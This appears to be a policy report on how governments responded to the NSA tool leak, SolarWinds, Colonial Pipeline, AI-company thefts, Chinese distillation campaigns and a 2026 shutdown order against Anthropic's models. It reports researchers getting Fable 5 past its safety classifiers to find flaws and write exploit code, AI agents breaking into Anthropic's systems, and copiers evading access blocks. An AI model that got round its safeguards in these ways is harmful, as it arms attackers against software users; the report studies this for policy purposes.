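The group, which called itself the Shadow Brokers, posted some of the tools online as a sample in August 2016 and offered to auction others. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, reported that the tools appeared to be genuine and relied on major flaws in commercial software. The release immediately raised the question of whether the NSA should have told the software's makers about the flaws. The auction failed (Fortune, 2017), and the group later published much more.

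It is still unclear how the tools got out. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* cites a Reuters report that investigators were examining a mistake by an NSA operative. Two weeks after the first release, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge amount of secret material, but prosecutors never accused him of supplying the group.

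The most damaging release came in April 2017. Rapid7's *The Shadow Brokers Leaked Exploits Explained* (2017) describes the leaked files, which included several tools for breaking into Windows computers. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw that the NSA had known about for years and kept from Microsoft so it could continue to exploit it. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised the tool had been stolen.

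| Date | Event | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers post their first tools | |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft repairs the flaw behind EternalBlue | |
| 14 April 2017 | The group publishes EternalBlue | Over 200,000 computers compromised with a tool from the same release by 25 April |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, a North Korean attack, locks users' files and demands payment | 200,000 to 300,000 computers in about 150 countries; loss estimates from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion |
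| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, spreads abroad and destroys data | About 65 countries; $10 billion in losses, by a White House estimate |
| 15 November 2017 | The White House publishes its rules on disclosing flaws | |

The April figure comes from mnemonic (2017), a security company, and shows how quickly strangers began using the tools. The totals for the two big attacks are rougher. Packt's *Pandora's box busts open* puts the number of affected machines in the millions, well above the usual counts, though its estimate of billions of dollars in losses is similar to others. In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. It could have been much worse if a security researcher had not found a way to stop it within hours.

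The leak was only one cause of this damage. As Russo points out, Microsoft had already issued a patch, and the computers that WannaCry infected had not installed it. Some ran old versions of Windows for which Microsoft offered no free patch until the day after the attack. NotPetya could also spread in other ways, even to fully updated computers, so some of its damage would have happened without EternalBlue.

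Still, Microsoft's patch probably prevented more harm than any other response to the theft. It required no new law or public announcement, only that the NSA tell Microsoft about a flaw the thieves already knew. But the agency knew by August 2016 at the latest that somebody had some of its tools, and the patch came seven months later. Telling Microsoft sooner would have given users more time to install the patch, but the NSA would have had to give up a working spying tool that might not have leaked. This remedy would not work for stolen model weights, which no software update can disable.

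### Rules on disclosure, but no halt

Five days after WannaCry, members of both parties introduced the PATCH Act in Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, argued that "one nation's cyber weapon is everyone else's vulnerability", according to a press release from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Lawmakers Introduce Bill To Enhance Cybersecurity, Promote Transparency*. The bill proposed modest changes to an existing review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which government agencies decided whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. It would have written the review into law, put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge of it, and added oversight. The NSA could still have kept some flaws and built tools to use them.

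Microsoft's chief legal officer went further and called on governments to stop stockpiling flaws, which would have been close to a halt. SecurityWeek (2017) called the arguments "morally appealing but politically difficult". The milder bill also failed. LegiScan's *US HB2481* (2017) records that the House version died in committee, and ProPublica (2017) lists no action on the Senate version after it was referred to committee.

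The White House then did part of what the bill had proposed by publishing a charter for the review on 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) connected the charter to growing concern about the government hoarding software flaws after it lost control of its hacking tools. The leak was not the only reason for publishing. News India Times' *Trump administration pulls back curtain on secretive cybersecurity process* describes years of earlier complaints about secrecy, and the Obama administration had already revised the process in 2014. As after Gouzenko's defection, an incident helped advance a proposal that already had supporters.

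FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reports that the charter included many of the PATCH Act's provisions, but quotes a critic who objected that it was "policy not law" and that any administration could change it. A former official who had helped run the process under President Barack Obama made a similar complaint in a review for the Council on Foreign Relations, preferring an executive order, which has legal force, to an agreement among agencies. Congress later required annual reports on the process, a small part of what the bill's sponsors had wanted.

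*The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017) explains that the charter explicitly allowed the government to keep flaws for intelligence work. The NSA had said in 2015 that it disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but a single flaw in the remaining 9 per cent can do as much harm as EternalBlue.

The leak did disrupt the NSA's work. The New York Times reported in November 2017 that it had slowed intelligence operations and damaged morale, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Security Breach and Spilled Secrets Have Shaken the NSA to Its Core* (2017). The Shadow Brokers had also publicly identified a former member of the NSA's hacking group, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. In *NSA Morale*, Schneier (2018) guessed that the agency would need most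 of a decade to recover. This harm came from losing the tools, though, and it gave the agency a reason to build replacements.

Halting the programme would not have removed the copies of the tools already in circulation, and it would have deprived the United States of intelligence on the same countries that were using them. The programme was also secret, so outsiders could not have checked whether it had stopped. American officials focused instead on the attackers, publicly blaming North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and Russia for NotPetya two months later. Prosecutors eventually charged individuals in both countries. The original thief has never been publicly accused.

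### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sold a program called Orion, which large organisations used to manage their computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service secretly altered an update, and about 18,000 customers received it. The spies then chose which of those customers to break into. American officials later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that had been breached.

The government learned of this largely because one victim, the security company FireEye, investigated a breach of its own network and reported what it found. No general federal law required FireEye to tell anyone. Members of Congress soon asked how long the spying might have continued if the company had kept quiet, and that concern became a leading argument for mandatory reporting.

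The first binding act came on 13 December 2020, the day the compromise of Orion became public, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions. This was similar to an access suspension, and agencies that met certain conditions could later run a repaired version. CISA could act within hours because an earlier law let it give emergency orders to other civilian agencies. It could only advise private customers to disconnect.

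President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, 150 days after the SolarWinds breach became public. It told agencies to encrypt their data and require a second proof of identity at login. It also told officials to write security standards for the software the government buys and to remove contract terms that stopped suppliers from sharing information about intrusions.

A president can set the terms on which agencies buy software, much as the government could attach conditions to the virus research it funded. The order could therefore influence companies that wanted federal customers, but it could not impose requirements on the rest of the economy, and it did not stop any work.

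The order took five months. The intrusion was serious, but it did no damage that the public could see, and it was discovered five weeks before a change of president. The new administration needed time to appoint people and draft the order. Biden signed it five days after Colonial shut its pipeline, which gave the announcement more urgency, though most of the drafting must have happened earlier.

### Colonial Pipeline

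The Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021 a criminal group locked files on the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial shut down the pipeline, partly because it feared that the attack would spread to the pipeline's operating equipment. The company paid about $4.4 million and began restarting the pipeline on 12 May. The Justice Department later recovered roughly half of the money.

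By then thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel, and two days later nearly nine in ten stations in Washington, DC, had none. Panic buying made the shortage worse. The visible harm came more from the precautionary shutdown and the public's reaction than from anything the criminals did to the pipeline. A frontier AI company that suspended its service after a theft could similarly alert millions of customers to an incident they would otherwise not have noticed.

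The first federal measures were meant to keep fuel moving. On 9 May the Transportation Department relaxed limits on the working hours of drivers delivering fuel to the affected states. As with the licensing pause after Three Mile Island, officials had a strong reason to end the shutdown quickly, and nobody in government was likely to order a longer one.

On 27 May, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued a directive to pipeline companies, described in DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives*. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator available at any hour, and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive on 19 July required specific protective measures.

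The shortages gave the government a reason to act, and it was able to make a rule in 20 days because it already had the legal power. Congress had responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001, with a law passed two months later that created TSA and made it responsible for security in all forms of transport, including pipelines. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024), a later renewal of the 2021 rule, cites that law as its authority. In an emergency, the law lets TSA issue a directive without the usual months of public comment, but a board of senior officials must approve it if it is to last beyond 90 days.

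TSA had also relied for years on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, and in 2018 GAO auditors found serious weaknesses in how it ran the programme. In 2014 the branch responsible had one employee. The operators of at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had told TSA that they had no critical facilities. Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity. After the attack, it was difficult to argue that voluntary measures needed more time.

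Acting so quickly caused problems. The Record reports that operators objected to the July 2021 rules and that TSA had to make them more flexible. A year later, TSA (2022) announced a revised version that set results for companies to achieve and was less prescriptive about methods. The agency had essentially issued its rules first and consulted properly afterwards. This was reasonable for a reporting duty, which does little harm if it is badly drafted, but a mistaken order about how to run industrial equipment could itself interrupt the fuel supply.

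The directives expire after a year unless TSA renews them, which it has done repeatedly. CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* describes an extension shortly before the change of president in January 2025. A year later, TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* provided for the requirements to continue. These emergency measures have thus lasted for years, probably because they never stopped the industry from working.

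### The six questions

| | Stolen NSA tools | SolarWinds | Colonial Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Hacking tools that worked against widely used software | Data from nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Company data, a ransom, and several days of fuel deliveries |
| Whose act | An unknown thief; North Korea and Russia used what the thief took | Russia's foreign intelligence service | A criminal group |
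| Harm people could see | None for nine months, then disrupted hospitals and businesses | None | Empty filling stations |
| Days to the first binding act | 14, to Martin's arrest; 459 to the charter, which lacks the force of law | 0, to CISA's order; 150 to the executive order | 20, to the first pipeline directive |
| What it stopped | Nothing | Use of some versions of Orion by federal civilian agencies | Nothing; Colonial had shut and restarted the pipeline by its own decision |
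| For how long | No stop | Until agencies met CISA's conditions for running a repaired version | No ordered stop; Colonial's own lasted five days |

The count for the NSA tools starts with the first public release, but the agency may have known of a loss earlier, in which case it responded more slowly than these figures suggest. The zero for SolarWinds also understates the delay, since the Justice Department had reportedly noticed suspicious activity about six months earlier without understanding what it had found.

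### A reporting law without rules

TSA's powers covered pipelines and other transport, but most companies that supply power, water, health care and communications still had no general duty to tell CISA about an attack. Congress tried and failed to create one in late 2021, then did so in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after SolarWinds and Colonial, and adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, weeks before the law passed, made it more urgent. This fits the finding that policy windows tend to open as experience accumulates.

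CIRCIA requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But the duty begins only when CISA issues a final rule defining which companies and incidents it covers. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, nearly four years and eight months after the law passed.

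Some of the delay came from events that had little to do with the rule, such as a shutdown of DHS. But companies had also asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork, and several other agencies already had their own reporting rules. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the new rule fit existing ones. The concern about overlapping rules is legitimate, since a company dealing with an attack should not have to spend its first three days filling in different forms for different agencies.

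Congress passed the reporting duty within a year of the fuel shortages, but implementing it has been far harder. The 24-hour duty that Ortega proposed for AI incidents could be delayed too, unless the law itself defined which companies and incidents it covered.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Executive Order 14028 also created a board to investigate major cyber incidents, loosely modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 with members from government and industry, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The order had told it to start with SolarWinds, the intrusion that led to its creation. The board instead examined a newer flaw in widely used software and never completed a review of SolarWinds.

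The board's best-known report came in 2024, after hackers linked to a foreign state had stolen tens of thousands of State Department emails through Microsoft's online service. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the board blamed Microsoft's neglect of security on its corporate culture, including the priority it gave to speed and sales. The board could evidently criticize one of the government's largest suppliers bluntly, even though it had no power to order changes.

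The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, citing "eliminating the misuse of resources". Digital Watch's *Trump administration ends Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that this halted the board's investigation. Annie Fixler, a cybersecurity specialist at a Washington research institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that replacing members was fairly standard for a new administration, but she regretted anything that made the inquiry slower or less thorough. In March, DHS announced that it was terminating discretionary advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

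The pipeline directives survived the same change of president. They had a law and an agency with its own staff behind them. The board existed only because an earlier president had ordered it, and it had few immediate beneficiaries to defend it.

In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a new board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by Congress would be harder for a later administration to abolish, though it could still struggle if the government left its seats empty or companies refused to cooperate.

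## Thefts, leaks and copying at AI companies

No government halted AI development after any of the known thefts and leaks at AI companies between 2023 and late 2026. In most of these cases the intruder never reached a model's weights. The clearest exception is the 2023 leak of a Meta model, and Meta itself published the next version's weights a few months later.

Distillation by Chinese companies prompted a national response in 2026 from the White House, three security agencies and committees of Congress. Their measures targeted the Chinese companies. The American government separately tightened its controls on computer chips, but neither these controls nor the other measures slowed American development.

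### Meta's leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this had little effect.

That March, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to collect 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and train the smallest LLaMA model on them. Anyone with the leaked weights could have adapted the model in the same way.

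After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive in June to ask how the company had assessed the risks of releasing it. No binding government action followed. In July Meta released Llama 2, a better model whose weights almost anyone could download and use commercially, which made it hard for officials to treat the leak as an emergency. LLaMA was also weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out the same month as the leak. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a government would respond to the theft of a model that its developer considered too dangerous to publish.

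### Secrets other than weights

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal forum and read employees' discussions of new technology, but did not reach the systems that held the models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion when the New York Times reported it in July 2024, so for fifteen months after executives told the staff, the government had no known incident to respond to.

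Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files in 2022 and 2023. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train its models, but the case did not involve model weights. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding was meanwhile negotiating to become technology chief at one Chinese start-up and founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

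FBI agents arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the rest. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and said it was not enough to prove that Ding had intended to work with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

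On 19 October 2026, more than two and a half years after Ding's arrest, the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with it. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of trade secrets, so the State Department could impose them even though the espionage charges had failed. The sanctions might worry a start-up that hoped to raise American money, but they would do little to deter a state laboratory.

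In late March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. One victim was Mercor, a start-up that produces training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The data may have included details of how Mercor's customers select and label their training data. A data supplier would not normally hold a customer's model weights, and nobody reported that any had leaked.

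After the breach at Mercor, Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta's suspension applied to only one supplier, and its own training could continue. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* mentions concerns about national security, but the legal action that followed was a private lawsuit over the personal data of more than 40,000 people.

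### Two cases in October 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the USB port of a television, and hidden behind it, in a conference room that its executives used. The company installed a camera, which filmed an engineer checking behind the television, and reported the matter to the FBI. Agents arrested the engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

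It is unclear who, if anyone, he was working for. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family when they argued against bail, and a judge ordered him held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors also said that the Saudi government had first paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military had later rebooked them. In court filings described by 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), his lawyer answered that the member of the military was a relative by marriage. The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He was out on bond by 25 November, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

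Later in October the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's scheme for letting outsiders look for security flaws. The agents got in through business software from other suppliers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the agents had not reached its model weights, its source code or its customers' conversations.

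Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity, and that it had cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Anthropic told federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers had repaired it. The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules of the scheme and how much the findings matter for national security. Both have an interest in the answer, since Cathedral sells security tools to the government and Anthropic needs customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

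*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who worried that if a new start-up could do this, "the Chinese aren't far behind". No order followed. It is hard to see what a halt to training would have fixed, because the weak point was an outside supplier, as it was with Mercor and with the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

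These cases probably understate the losses. The experts RAND interviewed said most top-tier state attacks never become public, so a foreign government may already have stolen a frontier model's weights without the public knowing.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distilling a rival's model requires access to it. American developers do not sell their best models in China, so Chinese companies have gone through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They have also bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes these methods, along with systems that automatically switch to another route when the model's developer blocks one.

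The questions cover the skills that the company wants its own model, the "student", to learn, such as programming. The most useful answers include the reasoning behind them. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the saved pairs, where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the student assigns to the American model's answer *y* given the question *x*. The student gradually becomes more likely to answer as the American model would.

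Each request used to copy a model looks much like one from an ordinary customer, so the developer has to look for patterns across many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of those to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

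Distillation is not improper in itself, and American developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that a ban would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can save a model's answers and use them as training data. He instead wants the government to punish the fraud used to get the answers.

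### The American response

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The memo did not bind anyone outside the government. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that it opposed the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies and that China took protecting intellectual property seriously.

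The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved Representative Bill Huizenga's bill to set up a process for identifying foreign companies that copy closed American models and punishing them, including with sanctions. The bill would not restrict the American developers.

The dispute escalated in July, when Moonshot released a strong new model called Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The next day Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected.

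In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. The advisory was a public attribution, like those after WannaCry and NotPetya. The agencies also recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. All three steps were voluntary. If a company wrongly suspected an honest customer, the last step would mean secretly selling that customer worse answers.

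In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. They had set out to learn why American companies were adopting Chinese models, and found that the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The recommendations also include sharing information about threats and penalising "illicit extraction", which suggests that the sanctions Bessent had threatened in July had so far achieved little.

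The firmest measure that autumn was a Commerce Department rule on chips, which took effect on 19 November. The rule, described by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such data centres abroad to run chips they could not import.

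The rule is only loosely connected to distillation. It applies based on how much computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies, so it would affect a laboratory that had never copied anything. It also extends chip controls that began in 2022, well before the current dispute. It could still make copying less useful, since a company needs chips to train on the answers it has collected. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these chips entirely.

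### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The three agencies called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and the House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. Fedasiuk thinks Washington exaggerates its role. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the company known worldwide in January 2025, mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. He also credits Moonshot with developing its own way of making many AI agents work together. He thinks ending the copying would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

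The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of the twelve existed. Two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, appeared in August and late September 2025, after the copying had supposedly ended. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, and the copied answers may have gone into those updates. That would make the accusation plausible, but it would not explain the original R1.

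In material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not deliberately trained on answers from OpenAI's models, although some of the web pages they used contained such answers. Their statement does not cover the accusations about Claude or the later campaigns.

The copied data could have mattered a little or a lot, depending on the stage of training in which it was used. The agencies wrote of "billions of tokens" taken by all six companies, while DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Even 100 billion copied tokens would be less than 1 per cent of that. But a model learns to reason and follow instructions in a later and much smaller stage of training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for one such stage of R1, so a few million exchanges with a better model could make a real difference there.

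The evidence is probably strongest for the newer models. The agencies wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Kratsios made a similar accusation. But nobody has published an estimate of how good K3 would have been without that data, and the argument can't be settled without one.

### Why the response fell on China and on chips

Officials saw the American developers as the victims. The foreword to the House report describes America as "investing billions and racing" and China as using stolen intelligence to close the gap. On that view, slowing American developers would reward China for the theft. Truman's government reasoned similarly about the Soviet Union in 1950, when the news about Fuchs helped to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb.

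The small American lead made a pause look even less attractive. The House committees cited an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, reached this level while already under American export restrictions. Anyone can download the model's weights, and the committees estimated that the computing needed to remove its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars.

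If copying really is the core of Chinese development, however, there is a case for restraint that the official response largely ignored. Copiers can only learn from models they can query, so an American company could give them less to learn from by releasing new models more slowly, or only to customers it had checked. This supports limiting access more than pausing development, because the company could keep training models without releasing them. Limiting access would cost the company a lot of revenue, which may be why the agencies recommended detecting suspicious customers instead.

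The response also went in the same direction because the government already had sanctions, export controls and criminal law that it could use against foreigners and thieves. Chips are also easier to control than models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once a model's weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Advanced chips are one, because few companies make them and a data centre full of them is hard to hide.

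People disagreed more about Chinese models already in use in the United States. Some in Washington wanted to restrict or ban them, while many software developers relied on them. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. By targeting fraud and chips, the government could act against China without taking cheap software away from American businesses.

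### The six questions

| | Six thefts and leaks | Distillation by Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Weights in the Meta case; otherwise internal discussions, technical files, training data or business records, and possibly nothing in the recording case | Abilities of American models, but no weights |
| Whose act | Hackers, a Google engineer, an unknown leaker and security researchers; the OpenAI engineer denies the charge | Six Chinese companies, according to three American agencies |
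| Harm people could see | Exposure of personal data in the Mercor breach | None that anyone has clearly traced to copying |
| Days to the first binding act | 9, from the discovery of the device at OpenAI to the arrest; about 60, from an FBI search to Ding's arrest; no known binding act in the other four cases | No known binding act against copying itself; the chip rule came 210 days after the White House memo |
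| What it stopped | No AI development; Meta chose to suspend work with Mercor, and Anthropic to disable some business software | No American development; the chip rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad |
| For how long | Indefinitely at Meta; until the suppliers' repairs at Anthropic | The chip rule has no announced end |

The 210-day figure makes the government look somewhat faster than it was, because American officials had publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, almost fifteen months before the memo. OpenAI's two cases suggest that companies, at least, have become quicker to involve the authorities. In 2023 OpenAI did not tell the FBI about an intrusion, and in 2026 an arrest followed nine days after it found the recording device.

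## The 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced frontier models out of use for the first time, although nobody had reported stolen weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Anthropic remained free to train new models throughout.

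The order came a day after Amazon warned officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The warning doesn't fully explain the order, because Anthropic's tests later showed that weaker models could do the same work. Officials had also spent weeks worrying about who could use Anthropic's models, and some distrusted the company.

### Mythos Preview and its uninvited users

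Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release because it was so good at attacking software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the model can find flaws that human experts have missed for decades and combine several of them into a complete attack. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

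Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a handful of people from a private online forum had also gained access. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access along with other tactics. Its members collect information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web, and they proved their claim to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the group had got beyond one supplier's computer environment.

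Accounts differ on when the group gained access and how long it lasted. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) dates the start to 7 April and describes the access as lasting "for weeks". *Anthropic's most dangerous AI model just fell into the wrong hands* (Weatherbed, 2026) gives the duration as two weeks. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) states that the group got in "just days after" the limited release, but also mentions reports that the group had used the model since launch. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) dates both the launch and the break-in to 10 April.

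Bloomberg's original report resolves most of the differences. According to that report, the group gained access on the day of the announcement, 7 April, and used the model regularly from then on. The later start dates are probably mistakes. The group had access for at least the 14 days to 21 April, but the reports give no end date.

There is no sign that the government ordered anything in response. According to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, an administration official confirmed at the end of April that the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations authorised access to the model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the company wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, and that the White House had concerns about both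 security and computing capacity.

This opposition was not binding and did not last. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access by early June.

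### From release to shutdown in four days

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous requests. If someone asks for help with certain cybersecurity or biology tasks, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.

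The American government had helped test these safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 too. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking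 abilities of every company's frontier models.

Senior officials met on Friday morning. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5* describes three subsequent calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials had asked the NSA to look at Amazon's findings, felt they had proof, and urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. He defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

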